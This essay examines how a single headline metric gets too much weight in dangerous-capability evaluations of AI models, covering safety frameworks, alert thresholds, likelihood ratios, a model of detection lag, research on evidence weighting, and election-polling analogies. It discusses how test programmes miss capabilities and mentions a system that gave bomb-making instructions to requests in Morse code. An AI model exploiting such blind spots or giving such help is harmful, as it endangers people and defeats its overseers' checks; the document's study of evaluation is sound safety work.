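# Giving one vivid indicator too much weight when monitoring AI for dangerous capabilities

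## What is a capability indicator, and when does one get too much weight?

A capability indicator is an observable measure that people use as evidence of what an AI model can do. The abilities that worry safety researchers most are hard to observe directly: helping a novice make a biological weapon, helping a criminal group break into a power company's computers, or doing the work of AI researchers well enough to speed up AI development itself. Because it would be irresponsible to test these abilities by letting someone try, developers, government institutes and outside evaluators give models substitute tasks, such as questions about laboratory protocols or practice hacking exercises, and infer the ability from the score.

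Readers can infer too much from an indicator, most easily from the *headline metric*, the one that gets most of the attention in reports and decisions. They may take an alarming score as proof of danger, or a reassuring one as proof of safety. Saying exactly when a reader has inferred too much requires a little probability and some knowledge of the tests and the decisions that depend on them.

### The tests

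A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm. The simplest kind is a multiple-choice exam in biology or chemistry. More elaborate kinds include open-ended questions and red-teaming, in which experts pose as attackers and try to get useful help from the model. There are also uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) draws on all of these. An outside group, Panoplia Laboratories, ran its uplift trial in a physical laboratory, comparing novices using language models with novices using only the internet. The trial had only preliminary results and covered an older Gemini model, so even the most realistic of these tests gave only indirect evidence about Gemini 3 Pro.

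Some models are tested far more than others. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which compares seven developers, lists more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek's R1. Scores also depend on *elicitation*, meaning the effort, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. If testers put in little effort, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

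### Danger thresholds

Developers connect test results to decisions through published safety frameworks. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, companies began publishing these voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A framework centres on a *danger threshold*, a level of capability at which a developer or government has said it will take stronger precautions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal form as an if-then rule. If a risk indicator reaches a given value, the safeguards must reach a matching standard, and if they can't, the developer pauses.

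The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now requires its signatories to give the regulator a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to a million dollars per violation.

Real frameworks fall well short of the ideal. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. A common weakness is defining thresholds with words like "severe" or "acceptable" and no measurable condition. When test results put an exact score next to a vague threshold, it is tempting to treat the score as the threshold.

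### How Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is one of the more explicit arrangements. In version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026 and the newest on the company's *Frontier safety* page, the danger thresholds are called "Critical Capability Levels". A model reaches the one for hacking, for instance, if it gives enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". A newer, lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", covers significant but not severe harm.

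Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" to find out how close a model is to either tier. It also sets an *alert threshold* slightly below each critical level. Because testing is periodic, a model could pass the critical level between full assessments, and the alert is meant to come before that happens. When a model crosses the alert threshold, the company analyses how near the critical level is, with outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually involve more safeguards, but if the model turns out to be far from the critical level, it may only involve moving the alert threshold.

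In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind based the alert on the evaluations. Under version 3.1, the company may also use expert assessments and other information, so the alert no longer has to depend on a single score.

The Gemini 3 Pro results show why that might be wise. The model solved 11 of 12 challenges in an older set of hard hacking tests, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that it had crossed the alert threshold but had not reached the critical level. Someone who saw only the first result would probably have thought the model more dangerous than that, while the second result alone would have given little reason for an alert. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next model, got the same verdict, according to its model card as quoted by ConductAtlas, a third-party archive. Including two Gemini 2.5 models, at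 least four models had crossed the alert threshold by February 2026 without, in the company's judgement, reaching the critical level.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the biological and chemical alert, and at first Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Later analysis found that it had not. The company then recalibrated its framework towards real-world harm, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the new alert threshold even though it did better than Deep Think on some biology benchmarks. So when an earlier model sets off an alert and a later one does not, the later model does not necessarily know less.

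### Leading and lagging indicators

An alert threshold is meant to be a *leading indicator*, which is expected to change before the event it warns of. A *lagging indicator* changes afterwards. For example, skill at scouting a computer network is a leading indicator of the ability to run a whole attack, while the number of AI-assisted attacks that investigators have already traced is a lagging one.

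Some thresholds are lagging indicators by definition. A model reaches Google DeepMind's first critical level for accelerating AI research only once people have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially against historical rates. A lagging indicator leaves little doubt about what it refers to, but it also leaves no time to prepare. A leading indicator gives more time but requires a longer chain of inference. If the model can do an exercise, it can perhaps do one step of an attack, and if it can do that step, it could perhaps carry out the attack.

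### False alarms, misses and the likelihood ratio

An indicator gives a *false alarm* when it signals danger but the dangerous capability is absent, and a *miss* when it doesn't signal danger but the capability is present. Whether an alert is false depends on what it was meant to indicate. Gemini 3 Pro's cyber alert would be a false alarm if it meant that the model had reached the critical level, but Google DeepMind never meant that. The alert was a warning that a model might reach that level before the next assessment, which is harder to judge right or wrong.

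How far a result should move anyone's opinion depends on both error rates together. Suppose that an evaluator, before running a test, thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. The test raises an alarm for 70% of models that have the capability and for 10% of models that lack it. (These figures are invented.) Among a thousand models in this position, the results would come out like this on average:

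| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Lacks the capability | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

About 27% of the models that set off the alarm have the capability (35 of 130), compared with about 1.7% of those that don't set it off (15 of 870). Most of the alarms are false, even though the test is decent, because models without the capability are much more common than models with it.

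The shortcut for this calculation is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable a result is if the capability is present than if it is absent. For the alarm it is 70% divided by 10%, or 7. For a quiet result it is 30% divided by 90%, or one third. Multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

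A 5% probability is odds of 1 to 19. An alarm raises the odds to 7 to 19, which is the 27% again, and a quiet result lowers them to 1 to 57, which is the 1.7%.

To *overweight* an indicator is to move one's belief further than the likelihood ratio warrants, in either direction. Someone who sees the alarm and becomes 90% sure that the model is dangerous has treated a likelihood ratio of 7 as if it were 171. Someone who sees the quiet result and puts the probability of danger at one in a thousand has treated a ratio of one third as if it were about one fifty-third. The extreme case is treating the alarm as proof of danger or the quiet result as proof of safety, which would require infinitely strong evidence.

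An indicator gets too much weight when it moves a belief too far, regardless of where the belief ends up. If the evaluator had started at 50%, she should have moved to 87.5% after the same alarm. Taking precautions at 27% is not overweighting either, because a roughly one-in-four chance that a model could help somebody make a weapon may be enough to justify them, depending on how burdensome they are.

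### Where the likelihood ratio comes from

The invented example gave the error rates, but in real evaluations people mostly have to estimate them. Measuring a detection rate directly requires models already known to have the dangerous capability, and there are none for a capability that no model has yet shown. The miss rate is the more worrying unknown. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities by an international group of AI scientists, judged that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. They mention a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release.

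Test designers can still influence the ratio. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leading ones, describes the kind of task that gives strong evidence that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability. The task has to be a prerequisite for that capability, so that a model that can't do the task very likely lacks the capability too. The model also has to fail robustly, even after testers have made the sort of effort that a malicious actor with full access might make, including retraining it and connecting it to any tools that help.

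Failing a test like this is stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose 98% of capable models would pass, but so would half of the incapable ones. If the probability that a model is capable starts at 5%, a failure lowers it to about 0.2%, while a pass raises it only to about 9%. The knowledge quizzes in biology and chemistry are supposed to work this way. Google DeepMind describes the information in them as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A record score on such a quiz makes a good headline but is rather weak evidence of danger, and a clearly low score after proper elicitation is more informative.

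METR's template would also have developers publish two scores for each danger threshold. The first is a score below which the developer is confident that a model has not reached the threshold. The second is a best estimate of what a model would score if it had reached it. If a model scores between the two, the score alone is little help in judging whether it has reached the threshold, and a single pass mark hides this range.

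### A model of biased estimates and late detection

All of this concerns one test of one AI system. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of a whole programme of tests while AI keeps improving. Its numbers are illustrative.

They place danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, with different tests for different levels. The true level at a given time is $y_t$. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test comes back positive. A function $r(u)$ gives the sensitivity of the testing around each level $u$. The probability that the estimate lands at or below some level $y$ is then

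$$F(y) = \exp\left(-\int_y^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The more sensitive testing there is between $y$ and the truth, the less likely the estimate is to stay as low as $y$.

Bova and colleagues sort the failures of such a programme into two kinds, bias and lag. Bias means that the estimate is below the true level on average. With a constant sensitivity of $k$, the shortfall settles at about $1/k$. Lag means that the tests detect the true level crossing the danger threshold only after further progress, or never.

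If the danger threshold is 5, danger rises by one unit per time step, and sensitivity stays at 0.5, the programme detects the crossing about 1.5 steps late on average and has just under a 10% chance of missing it altogether. Quadrupling the sensitivity cuts the delay to half a step. If evaluators run out of resources for building harder tests and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the programme that began at 0.5 has a 40% chance of never detecting the crossing, and even the one with four times the sensitivity has about a 10% chance. If the danger threshold is above the level where sensitivity drops, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Saturation, the point at which models score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them, would presumably have a similar effect.

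Concentrating the tests at the top of the scale delays detection by about a step compared with even coverage, and until then the estimate is far too low. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the effort between tests of severe dangers and tests near the current estimated frontier.

Any of these programmes can report that "no test has found the capability", but readers can't tell from that statement alone how likely the tests were to miss a model that had crossed the threshold. The chance of a miss could be one in ten or four in five, and the likelihood ratio of the negative result differs accordingly.

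The model has a large gap, as its creators point out. It assumes that false alarms never happen, so it is informative only about false reassurance. Under that assumption, every error is an underestimate and one positive result is conclusive, so it is reasonable to take the highest positive test as the estimate. If false alarms are possible, this rule becomes unreliable. Ten independent tests with a 10% false alarm rate each would produce at least one false alarm about 65% of the time.

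Bova and colleagues discuss, outside the mathematics, what happens when people merely *believe* that an alarm is false. Under a tight deadline, staff may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal, perhaps with new tests chosen for that purpose. The developer then still treats the model as safer than it is, even though the programme detected the danger promptly. In the worked example, the developer would get the alarm and stay at 5%.

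## Why does one vivid number crowd out the others?

People give some evidence too much weight and other evidence too little. In experiments from the 1960s by the psychologist Ward Edwards and his collaborators, participants who saw large amounts of data changed their beliefs too little. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the opposite error when they asked researchers how confident they were that a result would hold up if the experiment were repeated. A good explanation has to cover both errors, and the best-supported one has more to do with how extreme a result is than with how vivid it is.

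### Extreme results and reliable results

*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) distinguishes two properties of evidence. *Strength* is how extreme the evidence is, such as the warmth of a letter of recommendation, and *weight* is how reliable it is, such as the credibility of the letter's writer.

Coins make the distinction exact. Suppose that a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and someone has to work out which side from a series of spins. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the likelihood ratio in favour of heads is

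$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{h-t}$$

Only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters, so five heads in five spins is exactly as strong evidence as nineteen heads in thirty-three. Both give a likelihood ratio of about 7.6, which should raise a person's confidence from 50% to 88%.

Undergraduates who worked on twelve problems of this type, with samples of 3 to 33 coin spins, paid much more attention to the share of heads than to the number of spins. Griffin and Tversky estimated that the students gave the share of heads a weight of 0.81 and the sample size a weight of 0.31, when correct reasoning would give both a weight of 1.

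As a result, people are overconfident when the evidence is extreme but thin, and underconfident when it is moderate but plentiful. In *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1990) used this pattern to reconcile the two older findings. Edwards had shown people large samples of moderate strength, while the researchers were judging fairly strong effects from small samples. Tversky also reported the pattern outside games of chance. After only a brief meeting, people were overconfident in predicting how the other person would play a series of games, and slightly underconfident in predicting their own play.

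Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 older hacking challenges, an extreme share of a small set, which is the type of result people would be expected to overrate. How much this bias affects decisions is somewhat uncertain. In *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, Kvam and Pleskac found that people doing two simple perceptual tasks gave strength and reliability equal weight when choosing between options, but overemphasised strength elsewhere. The bias may affect people's confidence more than their choices.

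### Weak signals and forecasts

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler start from the idea that people know which direction a piece of news should move their beliefs but are unsure how large the likelihood ratio is, so they tend to move too far on weak news and not far enough on strong news. The three economists found this pattern in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets.

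In the earlier example of a prerequisite test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 2, and a failure has a likelihood ratio of about 1/25. If the finding carries over, people will be too alarmed by a pass and not reassured enough by a failure.

How much weight people give evidence also depends on the question they are answering. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave participants the same information and asked them either to infer an underlying state or to forecast an outcome. Participants underreacted to the information when inferring and overreacted when forecasting. Judging whether a model has a capability is an inference, while predicting what the next model will be able to do is a forecast. People could therefore give the same score too little weight in a safety assessment and too much in a prediction about next year.

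*Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which people simplify a problem by attending to whatever stands out, and then process the information imprecisely. The model predicts overreaction in complex environments with noisy signals, and AI evaluation seems to meet both conditions.

### What comes to mind easily

The older explanation for why a prominent number gets too much weight is *availability*, the ease with which examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people use this ease to judge how common or probable something is. This often works, because common things are usually easier to recall. But other factors also affect recall, and people don't correct for them.

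In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often as the third, but 105 people chose the first for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. In another version of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

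In the experiment closest to the problem of a headline metric, people listened to recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the sexes reversed. Of the 99 people who judged whether a list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they remembered, and on average they recalled about 65% of the famous names but only 42% of the others.

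*Availability*, an essay on the reasoning website Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study in which participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease and that murder was more common than suicide. Disease actually killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as murder.

A reader of AI news who wonders how dangerous current models are will probably think of the famous score first and may not think of the six unremarkable ones at all. This is an extrapolation from these experiments, which measured judgements of frequency, a somewhat different task from weighing test results against each other.

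Tversky and Kahneman also describe work by Loren and Jean Chapman that may help explain why a test can look more informative than it is. The Chapmans showed people patients' drawings together with diagnoses, and the participants greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes. Suspicion and eyes seem to belong together, and the illusion persisted even when the real correlation was negative. A quiz about dangerous viruses also sounds as if it should track the ability to make a weapon, so people may see that connection in the results whether or not it is there.

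### The dispute over vividness

Psychologists used to think that vividness by itself influenced people's judgments. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) gave people a hardship story about a woman on welfare. According to *Biased sampling*, a summary on the persuasion website Changing Minds, they told some readers that she was typical of welfare recipients, told others that she was atypical, and told a control group nothing about how typical she was. Readers generalised from her to welfare recipients as a group even when they had been told she was atypical.

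But a story about one person can sway readers for reasons other than vividness, and direct tests of vividness have found little effect. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and called the effect "weak if existent at all". In later experiments, participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but those messages changed their own attitudes no more than dull ones did, which suggests that people wrongly expect vividness to persuade others. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, concluded that vividness often has no effect, and that when it has one, it can either help or harm persuasion.

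The later meta-analysis *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) found more support for an effect of vividness. It pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations on attitudes and 0.39 on what people intended to do. The effect on attitudes means that the average person who saw the vivid message was more persuaded than about 62% of those who saw the dull one, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect. Removing outliers reduced the effects to 0.17 and 0.22.

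Even these figures are probably too high. The meta-analysis left out studies that reported a non-significant result without the necessary statistics, which removes mostly small effects. Its plots of effect against study size were also lopsided, as they would be if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Blondé and Girandola judged this bias unlikely because a statistical test for it was not significant, but I don't find that very reassuring because the results were close to significance (p = 0.07 and 0.09).

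A bigger problem with applying any of this to benchmarks is that "vivid" in these experiments meant pictures, personal stories and concrete words. In some of them, the dull message was the one with statistics, so a benchmark score would have counted as dull. If vividness in this sense matters to AI monitoring, it would lead people to give more weight to a video of a model breaking into a computer than to any number.

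There is good experimental evidence that people give a number more weight when it is extreme, as the coin problems show, and, less obviously, when it comes in the same unit as the answer. In an experiment Tversky reported, participants predicted the 1987 market value of twelve companies from each company's 1986 market value in dollars and its rank by profits. Half gave their predictions in dollars and half as a rank. Those who answered in dollars gave the 1986 value twice as much relative weight as those who answered with a rank. By the same logic, an official who wants to know how many hours of human work an AI system can do will lean towards a metric in hours.

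Layout can also matter. Tversky and Kahneman posed one probability problem in two forms. In the first, people saw a diagram of possible paths through rows of Xs and Os, and 54 of 73 wrongly thought that paths with six Xs were more common than paths with five Xs and one O. The second form had the same probabilities but involved dealing cards to six players, and 71 of 82 people got the equivalent comparison right. A chart and a table of the same results could therefore plausibly leave different impressions. None of these experiments tested a rising line, though. People do tend to forecast from a rising line, and they overreacted when forecasting in Fan and colleagues' experiment, but applying that result to trend charts is conjecture.

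### When one fact displaces the rest

Researchers have found it easier to demonstrate literal crowding out with a weak fact than with a strong one. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) describes a 2011 study in which Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman asked people how likely the Republicans were to win control of the House of Representatives. Participants who first received one weak piece of evidence in the Republicans' favour rated the likelihood at 56.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 64.8 among those who received none, even though a separate group agreed that the evidence supported a Republican win.

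The researchers think that mentioning one factor makes people focus on it and neglect the others that could produce the same outcome. A more charitable reading is that people expect an advocate to lead with the best argument, so a weak one gives them reason to suspect that nothing better exists. Either way, a safety report that opens with one mild warning sign could leave readers less worried than if it had left that sign out.

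### The dilution effect

Showing people more indicators may help, but irrelevant ones can also weaken their response to good evidence, which is called the *dilution effect*. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) found that people drew strong conclusions about a student's grades from the number of hours he studied, but much weaker ones if they also learned something useless, such as how many plants he kept.

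Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the experiment with half of the participants expecting to justify their impressions in a taped interview afterwards. Participants predicted the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. The experimenters told them to predict about 3.0, the average at their university, if they felt they had nothing useful to go on. Some also read details such as that Robert was cheerful or played tennis a few times a month, which at least 80% of a separate group had rated as useless for predicting grades.

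| Average distance of the predicted grade from 3.0 | Study hours only | Study hours plus irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| No interview expected | 0.575 | 0.315 |
| Interview expected | 0.62 | 0.11 |

Expecting to justify their judgments made people much worse at ignoring irrelevant details. One of them wrote that Robert seemed emotionally unstable, and so likely to have poor grades, because he had never dated anyone for more than two months. The same people also responded more strongly to additional relevant evidence, so they were using more of the information they had without getting better at telling which parts were useful. Reviewers who have to defend their reading of a forty-metric safety report could easily do the same.

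It isn't clear whether dilution is a mistake. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to the ordinary assumption that people mention things for a reason. Peters and Rothbart found in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that the effect depends on whether the extra details fit the stereotype. For example, details typical of a lazy student might strengthen the prediction of bad grades.

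*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* challenges the view that useless evidence dilutes good evidence. In its experiment, people estimated likelihood ratios directly from simple perceptual stimuli, so the researchers could check each answer. Participants were accurate about good evidence when it was mixed with useless evidence, but overestimated it when it stood alone. This is some of the most direct support for the idea that a solitary number gets too much weight.

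Adding irrelevant metrics is not a reliable way to correct an inflated belief. If they happen to lower it to the right level, that is luck, and with different metrics or a different starting belief they would lower it too far. Someone still has to decide how much each indicator should count. According to Bishop and Trout, statistical rules usually do this at least as reliably as experts with the same evidence.

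### Institutional reasons

Organisations may also have reasons to rely on one number even if everyone in them reasons well. The best documented reason is that an if-then rule of the kind Stelling and colleagues describe needs a definite trigger, and a general impression of forty results can't serve as one. It is plausible that staff then trust the chosen indicator more than they should, but the existence of the rule doesn't establish that they do.

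Cost is a likely reason too. Giving a new model an old quiz is much cheaper than recruiting novices for a laboratory trial, so developers would probably repeat the quiz for every model and run the trial only occasionally. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro fits this pattern, since its laboratory trial covered an older model, but one example can't show that cost was the reason. If cheap tests are repeated more often, their results would be easier to recall, and this availability would add to their influence.

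The idea that people share charts more widely than tables is conjecture. METR's graph of the length of tasks that AI can complete is famous, but to know whether its format is the reason, researchers would also have to count the charts that nobody shared.

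## What do election forecasts show about relying on one poll or one county?

It is hard to tell whether people have given an AI indicator too much weight, because the truth about a dangerous capability may stay unknown for years. Election forecasts can be checked against results within days. American elections have shown that forecasters can be misled by a survey with over two million replies, a highly respected pollster, or a group of counties that had voted for every winner for decades.

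### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

The *Literary Digest*, a weekly magazine, correctly predicted every presidential election from 1916 to 1932, according to the teaching website History Matters. In 1936 it mailed out about 10 million mock ballots and got nearly 2.4 million back. The Republican, Alf Landon, received 54% of these votes and President Franklin Roosevelt 41%. Roosevelt won the election with 61%, and the magazine went out of business two years later.

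In a random sample of that size, chance would rarely shift a candidate's share by a tenth of a percentage point. The *Digest* was wrong about Roosevelt's share by 20 points. More replies reduce only random error, and the problem was who had replied.

The usual explanation is that the *Digest* took most of its addresses from telephone directories and car registrations, which in the Depression favoured richer and more Republican voters. George Gallup, who was then building a rival polling business, promoted this account throughout his career. Lusinchi (2012) argues in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* that it is wrong. In May 1937, Gallup's own organisation asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. Voters with telephones and cars had backed Roosevelt, so the mailing list was good enough to pick the winner.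 The main cause was *non-response bias*, because the people who didn't return their ballots were overwhelmingly Roosevelt supporters.

A survey taken six months after a landslide is imperfect evidence, because some people will falsely say they voted for the winner. But the *Digest* had also mailed ballots to at least a third of the registered voters in Chicago, Scranton and Allentown, whether or not they had telephones, and its results there were as wrong as the national ones. Only one in five of those Chicago voters replied, and most who did were Republicans.

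Fairly modest differences in who replies can do this. Suppose that 55% of the people on a mailing list support Roosevelt and 45% support Landon. If 19% of Roosevelt's supporters reply and 30% of Landon's do, Landon leads among the replies by 56% to 44%. (These percentages are invented, but they produce a reply rate of 24%, the same as the *Digest*'s.)

### The Selzer poll of 2024

Ann Selzer ran the *Des Moines Register*'s Iowa Poll for 27 years and became famous for publishing unusual results that proved right. In 2020 her poll showed Donald Trump ahead in Iowa by 7 points, while seven other late polls ranged from Joe Biden ahead by 3 to Trump ahead by 2. Trump won the state by 8, as Bleeding Heartland's *Top Iowa Republicans smear Ann Selzer* (2024) recounts.

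On 2 November 2024, three days before the next presidential election, her final poll had Kamala Harris ahead in Iowa by 47% to 44%. Ma (2024) covered it under the headline *Poll with oracle-like status delivers stunning warning for Trump*. Researchers at the University of Iowa happened to be surveying students that weekend. *The 2024 Iowa Poll for President*, published by the Center for Politics, reports that among the 150 students from Iowa, the share who expected Harris to win the state was nine percentage points higher after the poll's release than before it. The sample was small and the comparison was not randomised, so the result is only suggestive.

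Trump won Iowa by 13 points, so the poll was off by 16. Selzer had interviewed 808 likely voters, which gave a margin of error of 3.4 points on each candidate's share. The margin of error on the gap between two candidates is about twice that, just under 7 points, so chance in sampling can hardly explain the miss.

Selzer's record was also more mixed than her best-known successes suggest. In 2018 she had the Democrat narrowly ahead for governor, but the Republican won. The Iowa researchers checked her final polls in 34 races and found that 28 of 68 estimates of a candidate's share, or 41%, were off by more than 4 points. If the 95% margin of error were really 4 points, only about 5% should miss by that much. The test is a little harsh, because polls with undecided voters tend to understate both candidates' shares, but her average error was clearly larger than her reputation suggested. People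 presumably remembered her striking successes more easily than her misses.

The 19-page review Selzer published contains a clue to her poll's miss, although she wrote in it, "I found nothing to illuminate the miss" (quoted in Little Village's *J. Ann Selzer retires, Trump accuses her of election fraud*, 2024). She had weighted her sample by age, sex and congressional district, but not by how people said they had voted in 2020. When she tried weighting by that recalled vote, Harris's 3-point lead became a 6-point lead for Trump. Too many Biden voters had probably answered the phone, which would account for 9 points of the 16-point miss and leave 7 unexplained.

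Selzer told Murphy (2024), in *Ann Selzer still searching for answers after final Iowa Poll*, that she didn't make that adjustment because a pollster can't know before an election that the same kinds of people will turn out as last time. She said she would not do anything differently.

Even a reader who trusted Selzer could have avoided overreacting by using a realistic figure for polling error. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr et al., 2018) found that polls' actual error is about twice what sampling error implies. Suppose someone expected Iowa to vote as it had in 2020, with Trump ahead by 8, and gave that guess a standard deviation of 5 points. The best way to combine the guess with the poll is to weight each by one over its squared standard deviation. Sampling error alone gives the poll's lead a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, which makes the combined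 estimate Trump by half a point. Doubling that standard deviation to 6.8 makes it Trump by 4.

### Counties that always picked the winner

Before the 2020 election, 19 of the 3,143 counties in the United States had voted for the winner of every presidential election since 1980, according to Ballotpedia's *A recent history of presidential election bellwether counties*. Journalists and political scientists call such places *bellwethers*. Biden won in 2020, but 18 of the 19 voted for Trump, as Good Morning America's *This US county has correctly picked every presidential winner since 1980* (2020) reported. The exception, Clallam County in Washington state, backed Harris in 2024, when Trump won, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Clallam County's presidential election prediction streak ends*.

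Picking counties by past success guarantees that some of them will have been lucky. There were ten presidential elections from 1980 to 2016. If every county had matched the winner with a coin toss, about three would have had perfect records by 2016:

$$3{,}143 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 3$$

If each county had a 60% chance of matching the national winner in each election, we would expect about 19 to have a perfect record by chance. This is a simplification, because a county that always votes for the same party has no chance of a perfect record. Still, chance could produce a list of 19 even if no county's votes tracked the national mood unusually well.

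But with luck of this kind, about 11 of the 19 counties would have been right in 2020, and the chance of one or none being right would have been less than one in a million. The counties failed together because the selection had made them alike. To have a perfect record up to 2016, a county had to vote for Barack Obama twice and then for Trump. All 19 had therefore just swung to Trump, and nearly all of them stayed with him. Seeing 18 bellwethers lean towards Trump would have been much weaker evidence of a national victory than seeing 18 independent signs of one.

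The same could happen to someone who searches hundreds of AI benchmarks for the one that best tracked past progress. Some would fit well by chance, and several good fits might all depend on the same recent trend.

### Why averaging helps less than it seems to

Averaging many polls protects against a single bad one, but it removes only the errors that differ from poll to poll. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) reviewed polls of the 2020 US presidential election and found that national polls from the final two weeks missed the margin between the candidates by 4.5 points on average, the largest error in 40 years. State polls missed by 5.1 points. Unrelated errors in the national polls would mostly have cancelled out, but those polls overstated Biden's margin by 3.9 points on average.

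The polls had missed some of the same people. KFF, a health policy organisation that also runs surveys, concluded that the polls were missing a certain segment of Trump's voters, and found no evidence that his supporters had hidden their views from pollsters. The polls had also underestimated Trump in 2016, by about three points on average.

*Shared error* is error that several indicators have in common, so that averaging them does not remove it. Its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that each of $n$ polls has an error $e_i$ with standard deviation $s$, and that any two errors have a correlation of $r$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of the sum of the errors has $n$ terms of $s^2$, one for each poll, and $n(n-1)$ terms of $rs^2$, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

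$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\right) = \frac{ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

The term $(1-r)/n$ shrinks as the number of polls grows, but $r$ stays. With a standard deviation of 3.5 points, ten polls and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 12.25 × 0.55, or about 6.7, so the typical error of the average is about 2.6 points. If the polls were independent, it would be 1.1. The table shows the error in points for other cases:

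| Correlation between errors | 1 poll | 10 polls | 100 polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten polls are worth fewer than two independent ones, and another ninety add almost nothing.

Agreement between the polls doesn't rule out a large error either, because an error they all share doesn't affect the differences between them. In the example with ten polls, someone who estimated the average's error from the spread of the polls would expect it to be about 0.8 points, less than a third of the real figure. Similarly, ten hacking tests with the same poor elicitation could agree closely and all understate what a model can do.

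### The 2026 midterms

Polls also shared an error in the congressional elections of November 2026, this time in the opposite direction. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, reports that the final polling average had Democrats ahead by 8.9 points in the national vote for the House of Representatives, and that the day after the election they were on track to win it by about 13. Later projections were closer to 14. Kellner (2026), in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, notes that chance could explain an error that large in one poll but not in the average of more than 20.

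Kellner calls this the largest national miss of the century. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, also counts individual races for the Senate, House and governorships. On that measure the polls understated Democrats by 3.5 points on average, against a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998, and 2026 ranks fourth. Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the polls had been equally likely to miss in either direction, independently in each race, Democrats would have had about a 0.2% chance of beating them in 18 or more.

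The polls were still useful because they captured the direction of the election, as Keeter (2026) points out in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*. But Stevenson (2026) reports in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* that the polling averages had the wrong candidate ahead in at least two major contests, the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race.

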